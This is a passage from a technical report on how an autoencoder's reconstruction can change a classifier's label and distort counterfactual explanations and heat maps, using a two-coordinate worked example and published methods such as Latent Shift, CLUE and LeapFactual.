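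An unusual input can keep its label, however. The point (−4, −0.9) also scores 1.1, and its squared distance of 4.81 makes it more unusual than A. Its reconstruction, (−3.5, −0.45), scores 1.3. The score rises because x₁ makes it positive, while x₂, which the autoencoder shrinks proportionally more, was lowering it. Whether an unusual input loses its label depends on whether the evidence for the class lies in directions that the autoencoder shrinks a lot.

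Across many points, reconstruction changes more labels from positive to negative than the reverse. If both coordinates follow bell curves, 36% of the originals are positive, compared with 31% of the reconstructions at β = 1 and 25% at β = 2. This happens because shrinkage moves every point towards the mean, which scores 0 and is labelled negative. At β = 8 or above, every reconstruction is the mean, so all of them are labelled negative. Reconstruction would probably have a similar effect on a classifier for a rare disease, since the average scan is healthy.

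A nonlinear decoder can return a different average for each region of the code space, so images don't all move towards one overall average. A flattened 9 moves towards the digits that commonly share its region, such as sevens, and can come back as a clear 7 instead of a blur of all ten digits. The linear formula is therefore a guide only to what happens near a given code.

Points near the mean are common in one or two dimensions but rare in many. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, point out that samples from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions concentrate at a distance of about √d from the centre, which is 28 for 784 dimensions. Halving every coordinate of such a sample would leave it at a distance of 14, where hardly any samples lie. A reconstruction can therefore be too bland to pass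 for a real image even though each feature is closer to its usual value. The classifier may never have seen anything like it in training, which is another reason its label can change.

### Why a small pixel error doesn't protect the label

Pixel error measures how much of the image is missing, but the label may depend on a part that contributes little to that error. In the two-coordinate example, x₁ accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance in the data, so a model that keeps x₁ and drops x₂ preserves 80% of the variance. The variance of the classifier's score is 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2, and half of it comes from x₂, so the same model loses half of the variance in the score.

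Where the error falls also matters. Erasing eight fully inked pixels from an MNIST digit, perhaps enough to remove the lower edge of a small loop, gives a total squared error of 8. An error of 0.1 at each of the 784 pixels gives 7.84. The average pixel errors are almost equal, but the first change may produce a different digit, while the second makes the picture look slightly grainy.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether class information in real photographs lies in the directions that matter most for reconstruction. They projected every training and test image onto either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance directions in its dataset, then trained a classifier from scratch on the projected images. On TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, test accuracy was 45% with the top directions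 holding 90% of the pixel variance and 55% with the bottom directions holding 20%.

The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the two sets of directions overlap in the middle. The sets are also defined by how much variance they contain, not by how many directions. The variance of natural images falls off roughly exponentially across directions, so the bottom set contains many more directions than the top set, which may explain some of its advantage. This hardly matters for a reconstruction, since a model trained on pixel error loses low-variance directions first, however many there are. A more important limit is that Balestriero and LeCun, like Dombrowski and colleagues, trained new classifiers, and an existing classifier may use only part of the available information.

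For images without a background, however, the directions useful for reconstruction and those useful for classification largely coincide, even when the code is only a fifth as long as the input. A plain background has no variance for the code to capture, so more of the code can represent the digit's strokes. Busier backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all made the mismatch worse. A flattened 9 can still lose its loop, but photographs and scans should on average be more affected than MNIST digits.

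Training time also affects which details an autoencoder can reconstruct. Balestriero and LeCun tracked several autoencoders during training and found that they learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones far more slowly. If training stops when the reconstructions look good, the model may not yet have learned the details that separate the classes, even if the code has room for them.

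They also trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten classes. Both autoencoders in a pair learned to reconstruct the photographs, and one also learned from the class labels. The two reached practically the same reconstruction error on training and test images. But at the same error, a classifier using the codes could be right about 50% of the time with one model and almost 90% with another. Reconstruction error therefore can't be used to judge whether a code still holds the information that determines the class. The experiment didn't measure how often the labels of decoded pictures change, because it tested only the codes. It also shows that a large enough code can hold class information and still allow accurate reconstruction, which may be why Dombrowski and colleagues found that new classifiers did about as well on the reconstructions of modern autoencoders as on the originals.

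### Unusual digits in trained networks

Experiments on anomaly detection show the pull towards common images directly. In a thesis chapter, Tonnaer treated one MNIST digit at a time as anomalous and the other nine as normal, and compared variational autoencoders with codes of 2 and 32 numbers. The 2-number model turned anomalous zeros and sevens into pictures of normal digits. This report calls these true-label changes. Tonnaer reports that the 32-number model rebuilt the same digits quite well and produced sharper pictures.

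Both models had a KL penalty, so the length of the code seems to account for most of the difference. The evidence is a few example images for two digits, with no classifier labels to compare. A missing class is also a harder test than an unusual handwriting style, because a network trained without any 7s has not learned to draw one. A flattened 9 shares its stem and upper loop with thousands of other 9s.

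Replacing an unusual digit with a normal one is useful for anomaly detection, because the difference between the original and the reconstruction reveals the anomaly. Tonnaer, Li and colleagues recommend using these differences to help people locate defects in 3D-printed products. For an explanation method, however, the reconstruction should keep the unusual part, because the classifier may have responded to it.

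A very short code isn't reliable even as an anomaly detector. On the images of 3D-printed products, Tonnaer found that codes of 32 and 64 numbers detected anomalies clearly better than a code of 2, probably because two numbers could not describe even the normal products. A short code can therefore erase the ordinary detail of a complicated image along with the unusual detail, so typical inputs lose detail too.

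In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) start with an input on which a classifier is uncertain and search a variational autoencoder's code space for a nearby picture that the classifier is more certain about. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In an appendix, they repeat the search on MNIST with codes of different lengths, starting from the test digits on which their classifier was most uncertain.

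With shorter codes, the resulting pictures were blurrier and the classifier was less uncertain about them. Ley and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder producing more generic, smoothed shapes when it can't reproduce an image well. If that is right, part of the search's apparent success comes from detail lost in reconstruction. A digit that was ambiguous because of one odd stroke becomes a clear example of some class when decoding removes the stroke, but in the explanation the change appears to come from the edit.

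The experiment can't show how large that part is, because Ley and colleagues report uncertainty only after the search, not for the unedited reconstructions. The search may also have been easier with short codes. Ley and colleagues limited the search to a fixed distance from the original's code, and codes drawn from the prior lie about 1.4 units from the centre in two dimensions but about 4.5 in twenty. The same radius therefore covers a much larger share of a short code's space and gives the search more generic digits to choose from. Measuring the reconstructions' uncertainty before the search would separate the two explanations.

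### Unusual inputs that survive

Autoencoders also reconstruct some unusual inputs very well. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) call this outlier reconstruction in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*. Their autoencoder, trained only on MNIST, reproduced blank images, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets. It failed on a picture of a shirt, so it hadn't simply learned to copy its input. *Outlier Reconstruction*, by Jeon and Yoon, has an online demonstration where visitors can try such images on a trained autoencoder.

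To measure the effect, Yoon and colleagues left one digit out of training and used the reconstruction error to tell it apart from the other nine. If unusual inputs always came back more distorted, the left-out digit would nearly always have the larger error, and the AUC would be close to 1. These are some of the results for two models with the same network architecture:

| Left-out digit | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
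|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.819 | 0.954 |
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 0.978 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.860 |
| 7 | 0.542 | 0.774 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 0.721 |
| Average of all ten digits | 0.677 | 0.839 |

The variational autoencoder had the higher AUC for all ten digits. This fits the idea that variational training pulls reconstructions towards familiar images, beyond the effect of code length. But the strength of the pull varied widely between digits. When 1s were left out of training, they usually had a smaller reconstruction error than the digits the model was trained on. Tonnaer's 32-number model gave a similar result, with an AUC close to 0 for the digit 1.

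Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that a network can rebuild some digits from parts of others. For instance, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. A network that has learned the strokes of nine digits may be able to combine them into the tenth, but a 0 or a 2 contains curves that are harder to take from other digits.

An AUC based on pixel error is an imperfect measure of faithful reconstruction, though. The digit 1 has little ink, so its error can be small even if the picture has changed. The same problem affects their results on colour images. For a variational autoencoder trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.191 for photographs of house numbers and 0.002 for images of a single shade of grey, but 1.0 for random noise. Plain surfaces are easy to reproduce whether or not the training data contained them. Noise is almost impossible to compress into a short code, so its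 reconstruction is always badly distorted.

The linear model leads to the same expectation. The point (−4, −0.9) was more unusual than A, but its squared reconstruction error is 0.45, against 0.66 for A. It lies far out in x₁, where the data vary a lot and the model reproduces deviations well. A is only slightly off centre in x₁ but further out in x₂, where the model halves every deviation. For handwriting, this suggests that an unusual combination of common strokes is more likely to survive reconstruction than a small detail that few training images contain. So a very slanted 9 may keep its label, while an upright 9 with a barely closed loop may lose it.

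## Counterfactual explanations that start from a reconstruction

A changed label or score matters most for methods that search an autoencoder's code for a counterfactual, because the change happens before the search begins.

### The common procedure

Suppose a user asks what would turn a 9 into a 7. Most methods that search a code follow the same steps:

1. Encode the original to get the code z = E(x).
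2. Decode the code and run the classifier on the resulting picture. In the first round, this picture is the reconstruction x̂.
3. If the classifier outputs 7, or its score for 7 has reached a chosen value, go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, calculate how the score for 7 would respond to a small change in each number of the code, move the code in the direction that raises the score, and return to step 2.
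5. Show the final picture D(z′) as the counterfactual, often with a map of what changed.

The encoder, decoder and classifier stay fixed, and only the code changes. After step 1, the original affects the search only if the method also penalises distance from it.

### How four methods differ

The xGEMs method of Joshi and colleagues includes such a penalty. It looks for a code that minimises

d(x, D(z)) + c · ℓ(f(D(z)), target)

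where d is the distance between the original and the decoded picture, ℓ is the classifier's error relative to the target class, and the constant c sets the balance. The search continues until the label switches to the target, and the picture at the switch is the counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues also used these pictures to test for bias. They trained one classifier to tell black hair from blond on a broad set of celebrity photographs, and another only on black-haired men and blond women. A separate network then judged the gender of each counterfactual. It differed from that of the original photograph in 17% of cases for the classifier with the broad training set and in 43% for the other.

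Latent-CF has no distance penalty. Its loss depends only on how far the classifier's score for D(z) is from a target probability, usually 0.5. A counterfactual stays close to the original only because the search starts nearby and stops early. Balasubramanian and colleagues proposed Latent-CF as a simple baseline. On MNIST, it changed 29.7% of the pixels and took 1.4 seconds per counterfactual, while a pixel-space method with a more elaborate loss changed 15.5% and took 7.3 seconds.

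Latent Shift, by Cohen and colleagues, calculates a single gradient at the original's code and moves the code along it by different amounts:

z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z  and  x′_λ = D(z_λ)

Here λ is the length of the step, not a variance as in the shrinkage formula. Positive values should raise the score and negative values should lower it, while λ = 0 gives the unedited reconstruction. Cohen and colleagues choose a range of λ that takes the prediction from a 30% fall to a 5% rise, and join the pictures into a short video. They also make a heat map of the largest difference at each pixel between the reconstruction and any shifted picture.

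Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, ask what would make a classifier more certain about an input, not what would change its class. Their classifiers are mostly Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, so that the output also reflects how much the training data left open. CLUE minimises

H(D(z)) + a · ‖D(z) − x‖₁

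where H is the uncertainty of the prediction for the decoded picture (its entropy, if the network predicts classes), ‖D(z) − x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences from the original, and a is a weight. The search starts at the encoder's mean and takes between 3 and 35 steps.

CLUE's map also measures changes from the original. To keep reconstruction noise out of the map, Antorán and colleagues square each pixel difference and restore its sign, so a difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 but one of 0.8 only to 0.64. For numerical features in tables, they highlight only changes of at least 15 percentile points.

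### The search can stop before making an edit

In the two-coordinate example, the classifier labels a point positive if x₂ − 0.5x₁ is above 0.5. Point A = (1, 1.6) scores 1.1, but its reconstruction at β = 1, (0.875, 0.8), scores 0.3625 and is labeled negative. A search for a negative label that starts from the reconstruction therefore succeeds at the first check and returns the reconstruction unedited.

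With two classes, the search can stop at once for every input whose predicted label changes in reconstruction. With ten digits, it stops at once only if the classifier assigns the reconstruction to the requested class. If a 9 were reconstructed as a 1 and the user had asked about 7, the search would start from the 1 and mostly show what separates a 1 from a 7.

Latent-CF can move in the wrong direction. If its loss penalises scores on both sides of 0.5, a search from A's reconstruction raises the score from 0.3625 to 0.5, making the point more positive when the user asked what would make it negative. Latent Shift always produces a sequence of pictures, but for A it would calculate the direction at a point that already has the other label.

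A penalty on distance from the original sometimes helps. With a two-number code, the decoder in the example can reproduce A exactly, and the reconstruction is wrong only because the encoder places the code too close to the centre. If the search continued after reaching the target class, the penalty could move it back towards A until it reached the boundary. With a one-number code, no setting of the code reproduces A's value of x₂, so the penalty can't restore it. In either case, the penalty doesn't help a search that stops as soon as the label switches.

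Antorán and colleagues measured how much reconstruction alone reduces a classifier's uncertainty. They passed MNIST digits that their classifier was uncertain about through variational autoencoders of different capacities, without a search. The low-capacity autoencoders greatly reduced the uncertainty. Reconstructions from higher-capacity ones preserved more of it, but the uncertainty after a search stayed about the same as capacity increased. So with a small autoencoder, reconstruction alone produced much of the reduction that required a search with a large one. This makes it more likely that lost detail also explains part of Ley and colleagues' success with short codes.

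### The displayed difference mixes the edit with reconstruction loss

For A, the difference between the final picture and the original is (0.875, 0.8) − (1, 1.6) = (−0.125, −0.8). All of it comes from the autoencoder, because the search made no edit.

Moving A itself to the boundary requires lowering its score by 0.6. The shortest way is to move against the classifier's weights, (−0.5, 1), whose squared length is 1.25. The required change is therefore −0.6/1.25 = −0.48 times the weights, or (0.24, −0.48). The displayed difference is about 50% longer than this and has the wrong sign for x₁. Lowering x₁ raises the score, so a user who followed that part of the explanation would make A more positive.

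CLUE's squaring would turn the displayed difference into about (−0.016, −0.64). The misleading change in x₁ almost disappears, but the large loss in x₂ remains. On images, squaring should suppress differences from a faint haze spread over many pixels, but do little to suppress those from a missing stroke. This fits what Antorán and colleagues saw with low-capacity autoencoders. The maps highlighted features that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce and that had little to do with the classifier's uncertainty.

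The same problem can affect tables. Balasubramanian and colleagues give the example of a borrower with a predicted default probability of 94.6%, which Latent-CF reduces to 48.5%:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 589 | 656 |
| Loan amount | $22,000 | $12,600 |
| Ratio of debt to income | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Annual income | $51,000 | $52,300 |
| Interest rate | 9.2% | 11.3% |

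Most of these changes make sense, but it is odd that a safer loan should carry a higher interest rate. Raising the rate may really push the classifier toward predicting a safer loan, or the autoencoder may have replaced 9.2% with a rate more typical for someone with a low credit score. A third column with the unedited reconstruction could show which explanation is right.

The bias test for hair colour has a similar weakness because it compares the counterfactual's gender with that of the original photograph, and some faces may have changed gender in reconstruction, before the search began. Both classifiers used the same generative model, so reconstruction alone can't explain why the rate was 17% for one and 43% for the other. The comparison between them is therefore fairly safe, but part of the 17% may come from the generative model.

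### The edit can be too small for the original

The Latent Shift heat map leaves out detail lost in reconstruction by subtracting the reconstruction from the edited image, but the edit it shows may not be enough to change the classifier's label for the original image.

Point B = (−1, 0.6) also scores 1.1. Its reconstruction, (−0.875, 0.3), scores 0.7375 and keeps the positive label, so the search does make an edit. The score has to fall by 0.2375 to reach the boundary, and the shortest edit that does this is (0.095, −0.19). Adding this edit to B gives (−0.905, 0.41), which scores 0.8625 and is still positive. Reaching the boundary from B takes the same change as from A, (0.24, −0.48), so the edit is about 40% as long as it should be.

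For a linear classifier, the shortfall equals the score gap. If an edit takes the reconstruction exactly to the threshold t, the same edit takes the original to t + f(x) − f(x̂), which for B is 0.5 + 0.3625. If reconstruction raises the score, the edit is longer than necessary. For example, the reconstruction of (−4, −0.9) scores 1.3 instead of 1.1, so its edit is a third too long. The formula is only approximate for other classifiers, but the score drops Cohen and colleagues measured on X-rays suggest that Latent Shift will often understate the change a diseased image needs.

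Showing the full difference from the original can give a better answer by luck. For B, the final point is (−0.78, 0.11), which differs from B by (0.22, −0.49). This is very close to the correct change, although reconstruction accounts for 60% of the fall in the score. The autoencoder happens to shrink B in nearly the direction that the classifier's weights require, but it moves A's first coordinate the wrong way.

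An edit that is too small is most harmful when people act on it. The bank in the earlier example adds 0.02 to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 0.2 for every open loan, and lends at 0.5. An applicant with £30,000 and two loans scores 0.20. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds her application as £34,000 and 1.8 loans, which scores 0.32. The search starts from this reconstruction, raises the income to £43,000, and stops at 0.50. The bank would still turn the applicant down if she followed advice based on this result. Earning £9,000 more would raise her score to 0.38, and earning £43,000 in total would raise it only to 0.46, because she still has two loans.

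### Features the decoder can't draw

Every picture in the search comes from the decoder, so a feature that the decoder can't produce can't appear in the explanation, as with the fracture cavity that StyleGAN2 mostly lost. Cohen and colleagues warn of this limit when they describe Latent Shift.

At β = 2, the decoder in the two-coordinate example returns 0 for x₂ whatever the code is. The point (−4, −0.9) is reconstructed as (−3, 0), which scores 1.5. The search then moves it to (−1, 0), an edit of (2, 0). This edit suggests that only x₁ matters, although the classifier gives x₂ twice as much weight. The original point needed a change of only (0.24, −0.48).

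A feature that the decoder reproduces weakly can also nearly vanish from the explanation. The edits so far were the shortest ones in the decoded picture. A method that follows the gradient in the code, like Latent Shift, produces a different edit because the decoder's scale w for each coordinate counts twice, once in the gradient and once when the decoder turns the new code into a picture. At β = 1, w² is 3.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the search weights x₁ seven times as heavily as x₂. From B's reconstruction, it reaches the boundary with an edit of about (0.30, −0.09) instead of (0.095, −0.19). A heat map of this edit would show x₁ as the more important feature, but that mainly reflects how much x₁ varies in the autoencoder's training data.

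This could hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a small marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and the autoencoder blurs the marker away. Every edit then has to change the lungs or something else the decoder can draw. The explanation would make it look as if the classifier relied on the lungs, when it actually relied on the hospital's marker.

A longer code would let the decoder render more detail, but it may also make the edits harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues compared codes of different lengths for a classifier that detects enlarged hearts. With a moderately short code, the edits visibly changed the size of the heart. Very short codes lost small structures such as the ribs, while long ones produced scattered spots that didn't clearly alter the heart. The comparison was by eye and used autoencoders without a variational penalty, but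 it suggests that the most accurate autoencoder isn't always the best one for a counterfactual search.

### The argument from realism

The usual argument for these methods is that a counterfactual must be realistic to be useful and that a decoder produces realistic images, so the search should stay among the decoder's outputs.

Realism matters when a counterfactual is used as advice. As Antorán and colleagues point out, telling someone that they would have got a loan if their age had been −10 is of little use. Realism matters less to an engineer looking for faults, since an unrealistic pattern that changes the label is itself worth knowing.

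However, a search can apparently reach codes that the decoder turns into unrealistic images. In *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that search an autoencoder's code for a face with a different label for smiling. All three changed the classifier's output every time. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when a set of images is statistically more like real ones. It was 105 and 124 for two of the methods but 443 for REVISE, a later method by Joshi and colleagues.

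Even if a decoder always produced realistic images, the argument would show only that the search ends at a realistic picture, D(z′), with the requested label. It would not show that the path there explains anything about the decision on x. A method that ignored its input and returned the same textbook 7 from the decoder whenever a user requested a 7 would give realistic answers with the right label, but they would explain nothing about the user's 9. To show that the explanation is relevant to x, the argument also needs the premise that the classifier treats the reconstruction much as it treats the original. This is often true, but the realism of the pictures is no evidence for it, and it has to be checked for each input.

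Antorán and colleagues tested whether people learn from these explanations. Participants saw a record about which a classifier was uncertain, next to a similar one about which it was certain, and predicted whether the classifier would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain record, and 62% of the time when other people had picked it from real data. This is good evidence that such pairs teach people something about the classifier, which did give those outputs for both records. But the records had only four or seven features, so the autoencoder probably lost much less than it would from an image, and participants didn't need to know which change mattered for a particular decision.

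Results on X-rays are less encouraging. Cohen and colleagues asked two radiologists how confident they were in 240 predictions, half of them false positives. Latent Shift raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on a five-point scale compared with ordinary heat maps. Their confidence in the false positives rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04, though the researchers had expected it to fall. The pictures may have made the classifier's reasoning look more convincing without helping the radiologists notice when it was wrong.

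### A reconstruction used as the counterfactual

In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) describe a method for explaining why a classifier lacks confidence in an image. The method uses the image's reconstruction as the counterfactual, without any search. As in anomaly detection, the difference between the reconstruction and the original should reveal what was unusual.

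They tested this on simulated views of the Moon and on German speed-limit signs. Each set contained 600 images with a known problem, such as noise, excessive brightness or an unfamiliar object. The reconstruction raised the confidence score above the required threshold for 89% of the lunar images and 75% of the signs. One problem was a 20 km/h sign, a limit missing from the training data. In the example they show, the autoencoder replaced the 2 with a digit that was in the training data.

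Pohland and Tomlin's use of a reconstruction is legitimate because reconstruction loss is one of the causes of the low confidence score, whereas in the other methods it is an error introduced by the explanation. Their score is the classifier's highest class probability multiplied by the estimated probability that the image is familiar. That second probability depends on how badly the same autoencoder reconstructs the image. They also score the original and the reconstruction separately, so they know that the two differ in the way the explanation claims.

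However, a high success rate is less informative than it seems, because an autoencoder can usually reconstruct its own output easily, so the reconstruction's familiarity rises almost automatically. The picture also doesn't show whether the original scored low because it was unfamiliar or because the classifier was uncertain between classes.

The reconstruction also changes the image much more than it needs to. Its average perceptual distance from the original was 0.59 for the lunar images and 0.49 for the signs. This measure is designed to match how different two images look to people. Changing pixels directly gave distances of only 0.02 and 0.01, but it often produced unrealistic images that didn't address the real problem.

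Pohland and Tomlin also ran a search that starts from the reconstruction and stops at the confidence threshold. It succeeded for 98% of the lunar images and all of the signs, but the average perceptual distances, 0.59 for the lunar images and 0.47 for the signs, were almost the same as without a search. Most of the visible change therefore came from reconstruction. For about nine in ten lunar images, the reconstruction already met the threshold before the search began.

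To test whether the reconstructions help, they asked LLaMA 3.2, a language model that can interpret images, to name the cause of the low confidence. When it was also given the reconstruction, its accuracy rose from 19% to 35% on the lunar images and from 19% to 31% on the signs. Most of the gain came from noisy images. For the unfamiliar 20 km/h sign, accuracy was 2% without the reconstruction and 1% with it. A stronger model might do better, but these results don't show that the reconstruction helps when the unusual feature is a single digit.

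A reconstruction can also count as a counterfactual for an ordinary classifier. The definition requires only a changed version of the input with a different label, and A's reconstruction is one. Anyone who has run the classifier on both points can truthfully say that this change would alter the decision. They shouldn't claim that the change is the smallest possible, or that the classifier determined which features changed. The reconstruction of the 20 km/h sign can't explain why a classifier gave the sign its label, because it shows a different speed limit.

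### What newer methods compare with

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with flow matching, which trains a network to transform one distribution gradually into another. The network removes information about the current class from the code, then adds information about the target class, and repeats this in small steps until the decoded picture has the target label. The program uses the classifier's label for the reconstruction as the current class. If the classifier labels the reconstruction of the flattened 9 as a 7 and the user asks for a 7, the program removes "7" and adds "7", and the two steps largely cancel out.

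In one experiment, Cao and colleagues measured how well several methods preserve handwriting properties such as stroke thickness and slant. They compared each counterfactual with the reconstruction, not with the original. On average, LeapFactual changed the thickness by 8%, compared with 17% for a gradient search that used the same autoencoder. Comparing with the reconstruction isolates the effect of the edit but leaves out everything the autoencoder changed beforehand.

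Measuring a counterfactual's error from the reconstruction can hide what the reconstruction lost and penalise a method that restores it. Suppose the original has strokes 4 pixels thick, the reconstruction has strokes of 3 pixels, and the counterfactual has strokes of 3.1. The reported error is 3%, but the counterfactual differs from the original by 22.5%. A method that restored the strokes to 3.8 pixels would have a reported error of 27%, although its result would differ from the original by only 5%.

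Their other experiments avoid this problem. For galaxies, they compared counterfactuals with the original photographs. For faces, they started from generated images, so they knew the code exactly and there was no reconstruction loss. A user's own photograph would have to be encoded first, which would bring the problem back.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) use a search almost as simple as Latent-CF's in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, adjusts the code until the decoded picture's score reaches the target, with no penalty for distance. For faces, they set the target at 0.75 or 0.25 instead of 0.5, so a reconstruction that barely crosses the boundary doesn't end the search. They also use the method to explain errors, such as a 6 that the classifier labelled 0. This is risky because an autoencoder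 may correct the digit by itself. They show three faces whose reconstructions differ in profile, eyes or hair, and acknowledge that no counterfactual method will work well on images that the code represents poorly.

PLACE, the method that Lenkiewicz and colleagues propose, uses both reference points. One penalty measures the distance between the new code and the original image's code, so it is zero at the reconstruction. Another measures the perceptual distance between the decoded image and the original, so it includes reconstruction loss from the start.

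| Method | Distance penalty during the search | Reference for the reported changes |
|---|---|---|
| xGEMs (2018) | From the original | Original |
| Latent-CF (2020) | None | Original |
| CLUE (2020) | From the original | Original |
| Latent Shift (2021) | None | Reconstruction |
| Counterfactual Attacks (2025) | None | Original |
| LeapFactual (2025) | None | Reconstruction for digits, original for galaxies |
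| PLACE (2026) | From the original and from its code | Original, for perceptual distance |

The newer methods therefore haven't settled on one reference, but all seven judge success by the classifier's output on a decoded picture. The 100% success rates that Lenkiewicz and colleagues report mean that the classifier gave every final picture the requested label. A search that returned an unedited reconstruction with that label would also count as a success.

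## Attributions and concepts computed from a reconstruction

Reconstruction can also distort explanations that don't search for a counterfactual. Attributions for images are usually heat maps, while concept explanations name features such as strokes. If a method computes either from a reconstruction whose label differs from the original's, the explanation can be true of the reconstruction but false of the original.

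### Three questions behind a heat map

A heat map may show one of three things: which pixels of the original mattered for its label, which pixels of the reconstruction mattered for the reconstruction's label, or where two generated images differ. The maps look alike, especially when a program draws all of them over the original.

For the flattened 9 that is reconstructed as a 7, a map of the original should highlight the lower edge of the loop, because the digit becomes a 7 without it. A map of the reconstruction can't highlight that edge, because it is missing, and will probably highlight the bar at the top. A map of the difference between the reconstruction and a generated 1 will also highlight the bar, because removing it turns the 7 into a 1.

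The bar is in the same place as the top of the loop in the original. Someone who sees either of the last two maps drawn over the original would therefore conclude that the classifier recognised the 9 by the top of its loop. But a 7 has the same stroke, so that stroke can't be what distinguishes the 9 from a 7.

### Contributions in the two-point example

The score in the two-coordinate example is x₂ − 0.5x₁, so each coordinate's contribution is its weight (−0.5 for x₁, 1 for x₂) times its value. The baseline is the mean of the data, which scores 0.

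| | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | −0.5 | +1.6 | 1.1 |
| A, reconstruction at β = 1 | −0.4375 | +0.8 | 0.3625 |
| A, reconstruction at β = 2 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
| B, original | +0.5 | +0.6 | 1.1 |
| B, reconstruction at β = 1 | +0.4375 | +0.3 | 0.7375 |

At β = 1, the contributions for A's reconstruction add up to less than the threshold of 0.5, so they explain a negative label, although the classifier labelled A positive. They leave out the residual, (0.125, 0.8), which contributes −0.0625 through x₁ and +0.8 through x₂. These add up to 0.7375, the gap between A's score and its reconstruction's score.

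A user who sees only the colours of a heat map may not notice that the contribution of x₂ has halved, because many programs rescale the map so that its strongest value gets full intensity. After rescaling, x₂ has full intensity for both A and its reconstruction. x₁ rises from 31% of full intensity to 55%, although its contribution also shrank.

The error is worse if the program explains whichever class the classifier predicts. With two classes, a feature's contributions to the positive and negative labels are equal in size and opposite in sign. For A's reconstruction, the program would report +0.4375 for x₁ and −0.8 for x₂. A user who knows that A is positive would conclude that x₁ supported the positive label and x₂ opposed it, when the reverse is true. Setting the program to explain the original's class prevents this reversal, but the sizes of the contributions still come from the reconstruction.

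B keeps its label, but its explanation also changes. The feature x₂ contributes more than x₁ in the original but less than x₁ in the reconstruction. The most important feature can therefore change even when the label doesn't.

The plain gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature, avoids these problems here. It is (−0.5, 1) at every point, so reconstruction can't alter it, but the gradient also can't explain what is particular to A.

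In a nonlinear classifier the gradient depends on the point. Suppose the classifier ignores x₂ until it exceeds 1, and the score is

2 · max(0, x₂ − 1) − 0.5x₁

A scores 0.7, which is positive, and the gradient there is (−0.5, 2). In the reconstruction at β = 1, x₂ is only 0.8, so the score is −0.4375 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0). This gradient gives no importance to x₂, the feature that made A positive. Many neural networks consist largely of units like this one, which output zero until their input passes a threshold, and shrinking an unusual feature can switch some of them off.

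### A map that subtracts the reconstruction

The Latent Shift heat map, which Cohen and colleagues call latentshift-max, answers the question about generated images. With z_λ as the shifted codes, its value at pixel i is

mᵢ = max over λ of |D(z_λ)ᵢ − D(z)ᵢ|

D(z) is the unedited reconstruction. Subtracting it removes any error that all decoded images share, such as ribs that the decoder always draws too faintly. But errors that change with the code don't cancel. If a shift in the code also sharpens the ribs, the ribs appear in the map whether or not the classifier uses them.

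Like the edits, the map can't recover a feature that the decoder has lost. In the two-coordinate example, the map is exactly zero for x₂ at β = 2. At β = 1, the map for A shows x₁ 3.5 times as intensely as x₂, although x₂ contributes about three times as much as x₁ to A's score. Cohen and colleagues draw some of these maps over the original X-ray, where a viewer could easily mistake a blank area for one the classifier ignored.

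They compared latentshift-max with three gradient-based maps calculated on the original X-rays, and measured each map's overlap with the areas experts had marked as diseased, where 1 is a perfect match. With the XRV-all classifier, latentshift-max reached 0.33 for an enlarged heart, and the other maps reached between 0.27 and 0.35. For collapsed lung tissue, it reached 0.11 and the others between 0.05 and 0.09. Similar overlap doesn't make the maps interchangeable, because the experts marked where the disease is, not which pixels the classifier used.

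The comparison is still useful for pneumothorax (air around a lung). Overlap was only 0.02 for latentshift-max but no higher than 0.03 for the maps of the original images, so the autoencoder isn't needed to explain the poor match. One of the radiologists in the study suspected that the classifier was responding to chest tubes, which doctors use to treat the condition. Cohen and colleagues think the images were too small to show the edge of the lung.

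They also tested whether the map depends on the classifier by replacing the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Latentshift-max changed faster than the other maps, which is good evidence that it doesn't merely trace the outlines of the chest. But both the intact and the randomised classifiers took decoded images as input, so the test can't reveal a feature that decoding had removed.

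### Explaining a decision through generated neighbours

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, explain a decision by describing how the classifier treats similar images. Their method, ABELE, uses an adversarial autoencoder. Instead of a KL penalty, this has a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the encoder's codes from random draws from the prior, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. ABELE then works as follows:

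1. Encode the original to get its code z.
2. Generate many codes close to z, aiming for a mix of codes whose decoded images receive the original's label and codes whose decoded images receive other labels.
3. Drop the codes that the discriminator rates as implausible, decode the others and let the classifier label the pictures.
4. Fit a decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no tests, that predicts these labels from the codes.
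5. Follow z through the tree. The tests along its path form a rule, such as "if the first number is below 0.5 and the third is above −0.2, the label is 9". Nearby branches that end in another label give counterfactual rules.
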